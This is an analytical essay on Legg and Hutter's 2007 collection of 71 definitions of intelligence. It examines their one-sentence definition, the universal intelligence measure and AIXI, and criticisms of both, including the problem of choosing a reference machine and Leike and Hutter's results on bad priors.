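# Legg and Hutter's "A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence" (2007)

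## What did Legg and Hutter collect, and why?

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is an eight-page survey of what people have meant by "intelligence". Legg and Hutter quote 71 informal definitions, which use ordinary words rather than mathematics. Eighteen come from reference works and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). At the end, they condense the list into one sentence of their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Its environment is whatever it interacts with, including its task. The chess program's environment is the board, the rules and the opponent.

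Legg was then a doctoral student at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Hutter, who supervised him, had posts at IDSIA and at the Australian National University in Canberra. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became its chief AGI scientist. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Hutter became a professor in Canberra and joined DeepMind as a senior researcher in 2019.

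The paper comes from a workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI) held in Washington on 20 and 21 May 2006. AGI means AI with broad ability, usually set at about human level, rather than a program that does one job. Few people used the term in 2006, and its exact meaning is still disputed. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang edited the workshop proceedings, which IOS Press published in 2007, and the paper is on pages 17 to 24. A Swiss National Science Foundation grant supported the work. Legg and Hutter also issued the text as an IDSIA technical report, dated 15 June 2007. They kept a version online under the title *Definitions of Intelligence* and asked readers to email them any definitions they had missed. A surviving copy of the online version has the same 71 entries.

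Legg and Hutter had a stake in the outcome when they published the collection, so it was not an open inquiry. They had already proposed a mathematical measure called universal intelligence in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), a month before the workshop. A magazine, The World of Intelligence (2005), had also covered their ideas for a machine intelligence test.

### Why they wanted a definition

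Psychologists have had usable intelligence tests since 1905, when Alfred Binet produced his. Legg and Hutter accepted that the standard tests measure something stable and predict school performance fairly well. Their longer companion paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), explains why these tests do not transfer to machines. Some items, such as remembering digits or doing sums, are trivial for a computer. An IQ score is also relative to some human group, whose average is set at 100. Such a scale works badly for machines, because one machine may outperform another by orders of magnitude and new technology keeps shifting the average.

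Another difficulty is that a tester can tell a child what to do, but cannot count on a machine to understand. People who test animals have the same problem, so they reward the behaviour they want with food and watch how the animal responds. Legg and Hutter pointed out that the result then mixes how well the animal solves the task with how quickly it works out what the task is.

Legg and Hutter wanted to compare humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so separate tests for each kind of subject would not have helped. They needed a definition that didn't assume a particular body, set of senses or species. They had little earlier work on machine intelligence to build on. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote that there was no general survey of definitions and tests, and that few researchers knew of any alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass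 for a human in conversation, and its variants.

Psychology had no standard definition of intelligence after a century of work, and Legg and Hutter also reported that some people had concluded that it "cannot be fully defined". They did not say who, but the psychologist Arthur Jensen is one example. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), a discussion between Richard Haier, James Flynn and Robert Sternberg, Flynn recalled that Jensen rejected the concept because it attracted no consensus and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn thought Jensen was wrong. Another example is James Drever, whose entry in the collection, from a 1952 psychology dictionary, describes his colleagues as attempting definitions of "what is indefinable". Legg and Hutter called this attitude too strong. They argued that many of the definitions, read side by side, mean the same thing in different words, and they used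 the collection as evidence.

### The symposia of 1921 and 1986

Psychologists had collected definitions of intelligence before. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators on what intelligence is, how to measure it and what research should come next. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise with 24 experts in a book that includes a comparison of the two rounds by Sternberg and Cynthia Berg.

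How much agreement one finds in these surveys depends on how closely one looks. Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko, in *Applied Intelligence*, grant that the fourteen experts of 1921 can seem to have given fourteen different definitions, but they find two themes in several of the replies: learning from experience and adapting to the environment. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, report that both themes were still important in 1986, and that metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself, had by then become a third. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, emphasize the continuity less. They note that the 24 definitions of 1986 came with a classification scheme of 55 categories, and they suspect that expert opinion had diverged further as psychology grew.

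The 1921 texts give reason for caution, because they show that people who share a vocabulary can still disagree about what intelligence is. William Stern had earlier defined intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life, which it seems everyone on the "adaptation" side could accept. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Colvin found this somewhat too narrow and preferred the capacity to learn, partly because that includes animals that learn only by trial and error. Thorndike, in the same work, took intellect to be the ability to respond well, judged by "truth or fact", and doubted that any single general power lay behind a person's performance. Lewis Terman, whose reply followed Thorndike's, agreed with an earlier critic that Stern's definition gives no clue to which adaptations are worth more than others.

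### What is in the list

Most of the first group comes from reference works rather than from experts on intelligence. Of its 18 entries, twelve come from dictionaries (counting Wiktionary and the word database WordNet) and four from encyclopedias, including the 4 October 2006 version of Wikipedia. The *American Heritage Dictionary* defines intelligence as the "capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", while the *World Book Encyclopedia* defines it only as "the ability to adapt to the environment".

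The other two entries in the group have more professional backing. One is from a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994, during the public row over *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book on IQ and social class. The signatories called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning quickly. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter treat this as a fairly mainstream view, and it probably was. But only 52 of the 131 researchers invited to sign did so, which is weak evidence of a consensus. Another 48 explicitly refused, though their refusals may have had nothing to do with the definition, since the statement also took positions on group differences in IQ.

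The last entry, from the American Psychological Association, is less a definition of intelligence than a description of ways people differ, such as in their ability to understand complex ideas and learn from experience. The psychologists who wrote it went on to say that no concept of intelligence was universally accepted, and that this was no cause for dismay.

The psychologists' definitions form the largest group and the one with the most disagreement. The best known is Edwin Boring's, from a 1923 magazine article: "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Sternberg and colleagues object that this is circular and that it blocks progress, because if old tests are the standard for new ones, a test that measures something new will look like a bad test. Legg and Hutter are more sympathetic to Boring. They argue that if intelligence affects many kinds of performance without being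 the ability to do any one of them, then pointing to the abstract problems in the tests may be the most concrete description available. That is a fair reading, but it is of little use for machines because it leads back to tests that psychologists designed for people.

David Wechsler, whose tests became standard, described intelligence as a single "global concept" that covers purposeful action, rational thought and dealing well with the environment. Howard Gardner defined "an intelligence", one of several, as the ability to solve problems or make products that some culture values. Under his definition, the same skill could count as intelligence in one society but not in another. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity", which concerns what someone could learn to do rather than what they can already do. Legg and Hutter use his definition to ask whether a young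 child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but can do much less, so the answer depends on how much time one allows for the child to learn.

Several of the AI researchers write about systems and goals. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". For Marvin Minsky it was "the ability to solve hard problems", and for Roger Schank it meant "getting better over time". A chess program that plays superbly without ever learning anything would fit Minsky's definition but not Schank's. Pei Wang requires a system to adapt while short of knowledge and resources, a condition Wang also defends in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. Peter Voss, the only one of the 18 to use the term AGI, describes it as a system that can pick up an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills on its own and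 improve its own thinking.

### How good a survey is it?

Legg and Hutter believed they had "the largest and most well referenced collection there is". The claim about size is plausible, but a count of the entries by source shows that the referencing is patchier than the phrase suggests.

| Group | Entries | Original source given | Second-hand | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference works and expert groups | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
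| Psychologists | 35 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 71 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

More than half of the psychologists' entries are second-hand or have no reference. Nine of the eleven second-hand entries come from Sternberg's *Handbook of Intelligence* (2000), and all nine go back to the 1921 symposium. Another comes from a popular book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the gaps and asked for help filling them.

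Much of this is harmless. Where Colvin wrote "an individual", the list has "a person", and Rudolf Pintner's surname is missing an "n". The entry for Jensen is more worrying. It defines intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance" and has no reference. *Definitions of Intelligence*, an undated lecture handout on a University of Illinois psychology site, has the same line but lists its author as unknown. Jensen may well have written it, but if Flynn is right that he rejected the concept altogether, we would need to know the line's date and context before treating it as his settled view.

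The bigger weakness is the selection of definitions. Legg and Hutter explain how they sorted the entries (an encyclopedia definition by a named psychologist, for example, goes with the psychologists), but not how they searched, what would have disqualified a definition, or what they left out. They collected the definitions they had come across over the years, and the coverage is uneven. Ten of the fourteen contributors of 1921 have an entry, but Thorndike, who doubted that there was one general power to define, does not. Neither does Stern, whose formula the others were arguing about. The reference list omits the 1986 volume. Goertzel and Wang, who edited the proceedings, each have an entry among the AI researchers, and so do Legg and Hutter. Their own definition is one of the 71, and they then present it as the definition they draw from the collection.

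How the definitions were chosen matters little for an anthology, but it does matter if someone starts counting them. The share of entries that mention learning, for example, depends partly on what experts think and partly on what two AI researchers happened to read. Dictionaries also borrow from one another, which makes counts harder to interpret. Legg and Hutter knew this and tried to trace each definition to its original source, but the *Compact Oxford* entry still differs from the *American Heritage* one by little more than the words "and skills", so the two entries may represent a single opinion.

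The collection also omits whole traditions. It includes no philosophers, although Sternberg and Kaufman mention that Aristotle thought self-knowledge important to intelligence. Nearly all the psychologists are American or European. Sternberg and Kaufman had reviewed ideas of intelligence from other parts of the world nine years earlier, so Legg and Hutter could have used that material. In the Confucian tradition, an intelligent person is benevolent, does what is right, and is devoted to learning. Taoists stress humility and freedom from conventional standards of judgment. Buddhist and Hindu accounts include determination and even feelings. Chewa adults in Zambia count cooperativeness and obedience as part of intelligence, and in Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in dealing with others.

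A few of the Western entries take culture into account. Anne Anastasi writes of what it takes to survive and advance within a particular culture, and Sternberg of getting what one wants from life within one's own. Both treat culture as the setting in which an individual does well or badly. The Chewa adults made a different claim, that treating others properly is part of being intelligent. No entry in the collection says this, and the closest, Cyril Burt's, excludes morality by defining intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral".

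## Do the seventy definitions support a single one?

In a short final section, Legg and Hutter draw a single definition from the 71 they list. They pick out three features that often recur: intelligence is a property that an agent has as it interacts with its environment, it is related to how well the agent succeeds at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combine these into a definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition leaves out learning and understanding, which many of the 71 include. Legg and Hutter consider both implicit, because these abilities enable an agent to succeed in a wide range of environments.

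In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter argue for the same definition at more length, but from only ten others, chosen because they saw a similar perspective in them. They write that nearly every one involves an individual facing some external environment, problem or situation. Several mention success or "profit", which require a goal, even if the definition leaves it open. The ten also strongly emphasize learning and adapting. Legg and Hutter infer that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance, and that intelligence must therefore be the ability to cope with a range of possibilities.

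The step to a wide range of environments is the weakest part of this argument. Someone can learn to cope with one unfamiliar environment and no others. Colvin's definition, one of the ten, requires only that a person can adjust "to his environment". Of the ten, only the definition by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton mentions a wide range of environments.

### How many entries mention a goal?

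The claim about goals is easy to check against the full list. A strict count includes entries that use "goal", "end", "objective", "purpose", "success" or a derived word to describe what the agent is trying to do. This excludes Merriam-Webster's "objective criteria" and Voss's "general-purpose system". A looser count also includes entries about solving or dealing with problems, doing well at tasks, profiting, gaining an advantage, acting effectively or surviving. For comparison, the last two columns show how many entries mention learning and how many mention understanding or comprehending.

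| Group | Entries | Goal (strict) | Goal (loose) | Learning | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference works and expert groups | 18 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 6 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 71 | 17 | 34 | 19 | 12 |

One of the eleven AI entries is Legg and Hutter's own. The six psychologists are Das, Drever, Simonton, Sternberg, Stoddard and Wechsler. Some only just qualify, such as Wechsler, who writes of acting "purposefully", and Simonton, who writes of "successful adaptation". The looser rule adds Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" and Dearborn's capacity "to profit by experience", but even then slightly less than half of the definitions include a goal. Another reader might classify an entry or two differently, such as Merriam-Webster's "deal with new or trying situations", but the pattern would be the same. AI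 researchers define intelligence by goals, while dictionaries and encyclopedias define it by learning and understanding.

Legg and Hutter would probably reply that a word count doesn't test their claim, which is only that the definitions agree when "suitably interpreted". They give some of these interpretations in *Universal Intelligence*. They read Anastasi's definition, about what it takes to survive and advance within a culture, as a definition about success, with culture as part of the environment. The 52 researchers of 1994 listed capacities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter answer that these all help people achieve goals, and that intelligence is the effect of such capacities rather than any particular set of them.

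This works for Anastasi, and for "profit" and "solve problems". It works less well for definitions such as the *Wordsmyth Dictionary*'s "capacity to learn, reason, and understand". Legg and Hutter show that these capacities are useful for achieving goals, which hardly anyone would deny, but they don't show that people who define intelligence as these capacities mean achieving goals. Good eyesight helps people drive safely, but an optician who defines eyesight is not defining safe driving. Legg and Hutter also don't try to reconcile every definition. They complain that Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking, and they ask whether a library would count as intelligent under Henmon's definition, which mentions only knowledge and the capacity for it.

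The main idea in Legg and Hutter's definition was already on their list. David Fogel, a researcher in evolutionary computation, had written in 1995 of systems that "meet goals in a range of environments". The main difference is that Fogel's definition classifies systems as intelligent or not, while Legg and Hutter's treats intelligence as a matter of degree. Most of their wording also appears in two other entries: McCarthy's has "the ability to achieve goals in the world", and Simonton's ends with "a wide range of environments". But McCarthy wrote of the "computational part" of that ability, and Legg and Hutter dropped the qualification. Read literally, their definition also counts physical strength and wealth toward intelligence, because both help with many goals.

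### The measure came before the survey

Legg and Hutter write in the collection's introduction that similarities between the definitions led them to believe a single general definition was possible. In *Universal Intelligence*, they instead trace the work to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had introduced in 2000. Hutter had also defined a way to rank agents by intelligence, which he designed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI ranks highest. Legg and Hutter derived universal intelligence from that ranking and published a short description of it in 2005.

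Legg and Hutter's paper of April 2006 already contains the one-sentence definition, word for word. They drew it from six definitions, of which only Wechsler's passes the strict rule above. The 2007 collection has more than sixty others, but the sentence did not change. The survey therefore looks more like a justification for the definition than its source. Still, they may well have known many of the other definitions by 2006, since they had been collecting for years, and the similarities may have encouraged them.

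This weakens the suggestion that the 71 definitions converge on the sentence by themselves. Someone who starts from an agent that maximizes reward will look for goals, and will be inclined to find one in "profit by experience". Part of Legg and Hutter's case for the validity of their formal measure is that they formalized a mainstream informal definition step by step. That part of the case is weaker if the definition is mainstream mainly among AI researchers.

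Legg and Hutter's definition could be right even if the seventy definitions don't support it. In 2006 they made another argument for it that doesn't depend on a survey. They wrote that even people with other views of intelligence will agree that a general and flexible ability to succeed at many kinds of problems is a central aim for anyone who wants more useful machines. They added that this definition can be formalized.

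Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people use a word, from working definitions, which propose a use for research. Wang judges working definitions by four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. By these standards, Wang finds Legg and Hutter's definition exact and simple but sees problems with its similarity and fruitfulness. Wang also thinks it a mistake to treat the various definitions as parts of a single whole. Researchers who try to copy the brain, imitate human behaviour, solve hard problems, reproduce separate mental functions or find general principles have different aims, and no single system can satisfy all of them equally.

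Legg and Hutter's own definition is easier to defend as a working definition, because it then doesn't need support from most of the definitions they collected. But it still needs reasons wherever those definitions conflict and it agrees with only some of them.

### Do limited resources belong in the definition?

Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. Wang requires a system to adapt with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter call such limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that a definition needn't mention the limits if they are unavoidable, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people would not consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than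 a human just because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficiency matters in practice, but treat it as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence a system gets from a given amount of computation.

Wang quotes this passage and replies to it in the book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Much of the dispute depends on the word "insufficient", which Wang distinguishes from "limited". A payroll program's resources are limited because it runs on a finite computer, but they are sufficient because it has a complete procedure for its task and enough time to carry it out. Wang's stricter condition applies to a system with fixed capacity that can receive new tasks at any moment and under time pressure, and that cannot refuse a task just because its content is unfamiliar. Many real machines don't meet this condition, so it is not superfluous.

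Whether it is wrong is harder to settle. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang argues that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system won't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. Wang adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to go through every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The rat example doesn't answer this objection, because Wang never claimed that a smaller brain deserves a higher score. But Legg and Hutter can still say that a machine that solves every problem put to it is intelligent by any standard they care about, whatever method it uses.

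Wang's own definition has the awkward consequence that a system whose adjustments make things worse is still adaptive if they made sense given its past experience, because Wang defines adaptation as the attempt rather than the result. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggested giving success at tasks a somewhat larger role, which would be closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepted Wang's proposal as one definition of AI but not the only one.

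### Ability now or ability to learn?

The comparison of child and adult depended on how much time to allow for learning. Legg and Hutter answer that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of solutions. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

Legg and Hutter care about how much an agent can learn from little data, but not about how efficiently it computes. An agent that tries a million wrong actions in its environment does badly, because it could have been collecting rewards in the meantime. It would lose no rewards by considering those actions internally first and then taking the right one.

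Legg and Hutter's definition still allows an agent's ability to come from either learning or knowledge its designer built in. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the two. S(t) is a system's problem-solving ability at time t, and its rate of change, S′(t), is how fast the system is improving. An ordinary program may have a high S, but its S′ is zero because it never gets better. A typical machine learning system improves during training and then levels off, while a system that never stops adapting keeps S′ above zero. Wang calls S "skill" and thinks S′ is closer to what people mean by intelligence. François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on a similar distinction in 2019.

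Wang also explains why people confuse what someone can do with how fast they learn. Humans start life with fairly similar abilities, so what an adult can do is a rough guide to how fast that person learns. Computers don't start out similar, so a high score is little evidence of their ability to learn. This explanation seems right. Wang's other argument, that IQ measures a rate because it is mental age divided by actual age, is weaker, since it relies on Stern's original formula, which modern tests don't use.

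Legg and Hutter can reply that requiring a "wide range" of environments solves the problem. A designer can prepare an agent for some environments but not all, so an agent that can't learn will fail in most. The strength of this reply depends on how wide the range is and how much of it the designer could foresee, and the informal definition specifies neither.

### Does it matter what happens inside?

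The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up each reply in an enormous table. The table would be too large to build, but it is logically possible, and Block concluded that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. John Searle made a related argument with his Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules, and people outside think a Chinese speaker is replying. Searle argued that it is possible to produce the right answers without any understanding.

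Legg and Hutter acknowledge that both arguments apply to their measure, as they do to any test based only on behaviour. If a giant table could succeed in a huge range of environments, they would call it intelligent and "simply do not care" how it worked. They reply to Searle that understanding has practical importance only if it affects performance, in which case their measure already captures it in part. They are not sure how one would define understanding that made no difference to performance. They treat consciousness, emotion and free will the same way.

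This position is consistent and suits engineers who want to know what a machine can do, but it is less convincing as a reading of the list. Two thirds of the reference works mention understanding or comprehension, and most people who use those words probably mean more than an effect on performance. Ricardo Gudwin, one of the AI researchers in the collection, also disagrees with a purely external test and wants to examine a system's architecture and processes.

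Legg and Hutter exclude resources from their definition, so they can't make the obvious objection to Block's look-up table, that it would be impossibly large. Wang can, because a system that has to work with insufficient resources couldn't store a table of every answer. *Universal Intelligence* also mentions David Dowe's suggestion that the Turing test require the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, which a bare look-up table would not have.

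### What do researchers say when asked?

Two surveys asked people for their views on defining intelligence or AI. Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, sought opinions on definitions of intelligence from people in a range of professions, to help create a unified message about the definition and goal of AI. They invited participants openly, for example in CPS-VO's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, so the respondents probably selected themselves in part. Their invitation cited a 2016 survey of AI educators by Michael Wollowski, Peter Norvig and others, which had found a stark difference of opinion about how to define AI.

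Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, used Legg and Hutter's list to design a survey. They considered more than seventy definitions too many for a questionnaire, so they extracted ten criteria from the list and other literature and gave each a short explanation. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers completed the survey and ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". Most were academics in Europe or North America. Another 86 people started but did not finish, and many stopped after the questions about their background.

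Generalization came first, with 86%, followed by adaptability and reasoning with 83% each. Goal achievement got 55% and interaction with an environment 45%. Of Legg and Hutter's three features, these results support adaptation more strongly than the other two. Interaction with an environment got the least support of the three, even though they had called it common to practically all definitions.

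The survey's wording explains some of this. Højer and colleagues described goal achievement as "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks", which sounds like narrow software. They described generalization as "successfully handling new types of data and situations", so the most popular criterion includes success. Respondents may also have left a box empty because they took the criterion for granted. The survey therefore shows only that nearly half of these researchers don't think of goals first, not that they reject them.

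Researchers in different fields and at different career stages mostly chose the same criteria, but they still disagreed about whether the language models of the time were intelligent. About 56% of students considered the models intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not.

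## How does the one-sentence definition become a measure?

Legg and Hutter turn their sentence into a formula by defining each part mathematically. The agent, π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each thing the agent might observe next. The agent and the environment take turns. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works inside, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

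Goals are harder to represent. If a designer builds a goal into an agent, the agent can have only that goal. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as people do when they test animals. With each observation, the environment sends the agent a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can. The environment's designer decides what earns a reward, so the same setup can represent winning a game or solving a puzzle. In their example, someone tosses two coins and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always "one", but if the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change the guess.

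Success then means total reward, but which agent does better can depend on when the rewards are added up. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and keeps doing it. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 turns they have about 900 and 936. Researchers usually handle this by discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed percentage for every turn of delay. At 5% per turn, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on a choice of discount rate, because for any planning horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

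Legg and Hutter only allow environments that give at most 1 in total reward, however long the interaction lasts. In an endless coin game, for example, the rewards would have to shrink. The success of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is its expected total reward, so it lies between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it seems odd to assume the universe has such a limit. They answer that the universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of what happens, and a more accurate model would put it in a separate goal system.

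Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program could calculate. These can include random environments. For example, a short program can calculate the odds for a series of coin tosses, even though no program can predict the results.

### Why simple environments count more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so one can't weight them equally and take the average. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, and many hypotheses will fit what it has seen. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test will answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter infer that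 using Occam's razor is part of intelligence, and they want a measure under which agents that use it do better on average.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to specify a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which makes the weight 2^−K(μ). The complete measure, universal intelligence, is:

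**Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)**

The measure multiplies the agent's expected total reward in each computable environment μ with limited rewards by that environment's weight, then adds up the results.

A complex environment can be easy to do well in. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It still gets a low weight, because an environment's weight depends on how long its description is, not on how hard it is to do well there.

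The following toy example, with invented numbers, has only three environments and two agents.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 2 bits | 4 bits | 10 bits | |
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 | |
| Specialist's expected reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Generalist's expected reward | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.181 |

The specialist is perfect in environment C and useless elsewhere. The generalist is mediocre but scores about 180 times as high, because it earns something in the two simple environments. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, has very low universal intelligence, lower than a basic program that just records which actions have led to rewards after each observation. They rank that program below one that remembers two turns, and rank that one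 below a program that also plans two turns ahead. These rankings are plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for them informally and do not calculate any scores.

### The highest possible score

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest score. On each turn AIXI considers every computable environment, weighs it by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Υ is an expected reward under the same simplicity weights, so no agent can beat AIXI. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states more generally that an agent has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence exactly when it acts optimally according to the chosen weights. AIXI's top score follows from the definition, so it isn't independent evidence that the definition is right. The score is still useful as an upper limit, and *From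 AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the endpoint of a scale of intelligence.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program for something with certainty would require running every shorter program, and some of those never stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter accept this limitation to keep the definition clean, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can rule out every regularity. If they instead defined randomness as passing certain tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

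### Changing the reference machine

Suppose we keep the three environments and both agents from the toy example but use a different reference machine, on which the complexities are 5, 7 and 1 bits. The weights become 1/32, 1/128 and 1/2. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.073, so their ranking flips. This dependence on the choice of reference machine is the main technical objection to universal intelligence.

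Switching universal machines changes Kolmogorov complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, because any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first gets a translation program. But each bit of change in K doubles or halves an environment's weight, so the weights can still change by a large factor. In the toy example, environment C becomes 9 bits simpler, which multiplies its weight by 512. Real translation programs are usually much longer than 9 bits.

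Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that "the relative intelligence of agents can change" with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines being compared were simple, and they suggested limiting the machine's complexity. They mentioned Markus Müller's attempt to identify the simplest universal machines, but wrote that nobody had found an elegant solution. These concessions are hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same section, that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

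Hutter later helped to show how serious the problem is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied what happens when one changes the weights, which they call a universal prior as long as every environment gets some weight and the total is at most 1. They used a slightly larger class of environments than the 2007 paper and discounted future rewards. They proved three results that hold for any margin ε, however small:

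- For any version of AIXI, there is a universal prior under which it scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable agent, there is a universal prior under which it scores within ε of the maximum. This includes an agent that does nothing.
- For any universal prior used to score agents, there is another prior such that an AIXI built with it scores within ε of the minimum.

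To prove the AIXI result, Leike and Hutter take AIXI's first action and construct an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward forever. They then give this environment almost all the weight. For the other two results, they use a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. AIXI with this prior will follow the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and it won't explore enough to learn that deviating wouldn't end its rewards.

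Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes the stronger claim that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. Leike and Hutter's results support this if the agent has a finite lifetime, since there is then a prior under which all agents are equally good. If the lifetime is unlimited, they only prove that a computable agent can get as close to the maximum as one likes. Bennett's earlier *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) attributes the problem to rating software alone, which it argues makes no sense because software only acts through something that interprets it. Bennett proposes to model software, hardware and surroundings together. But the optimum in that theory holds within a fixed "abstraction layer", roughly the set of statements that a given system can express, so one still has to choose the layer.

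Leike and Hutter show that bad reference machines exist, but their results don't show that ordinary programming languages are bad. They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, though nobody has a good definition of "natural". One could require a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but one would still have to choose that machine. Müller's attempt also failed, because the distribution over machines he was looking for does not exist.

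More exploration would help AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. This can help an agent recover from a bad prior, but whoever scores the agents still has to decide which prior to use.

### Is the world simple?

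In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised 2026), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to Occam's razor itself. They welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but they find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They accept that simplicity can matter in machine learning, for example because simple models may generalize better, but point out that this argument doesn't assume the truth is simple.

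The complaint about vagueness is only partly right, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. The other complaint is stronger, because Legg and Hutter's number sequence shows that people who write IQ tests expect simple answers, but doesn't show that simple answers are usually correct in the world.

Legg and Hutter also need Occam's razor to answer a different criticism. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem implies, roughly, that no method does better than any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Bruce Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is therefore impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply because they weight environments unequally. They are right, but this means one agent can be more intelligent than another only because of those weights. They add that some other theorem might limit how well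 computable agents can do, though they knew of none.

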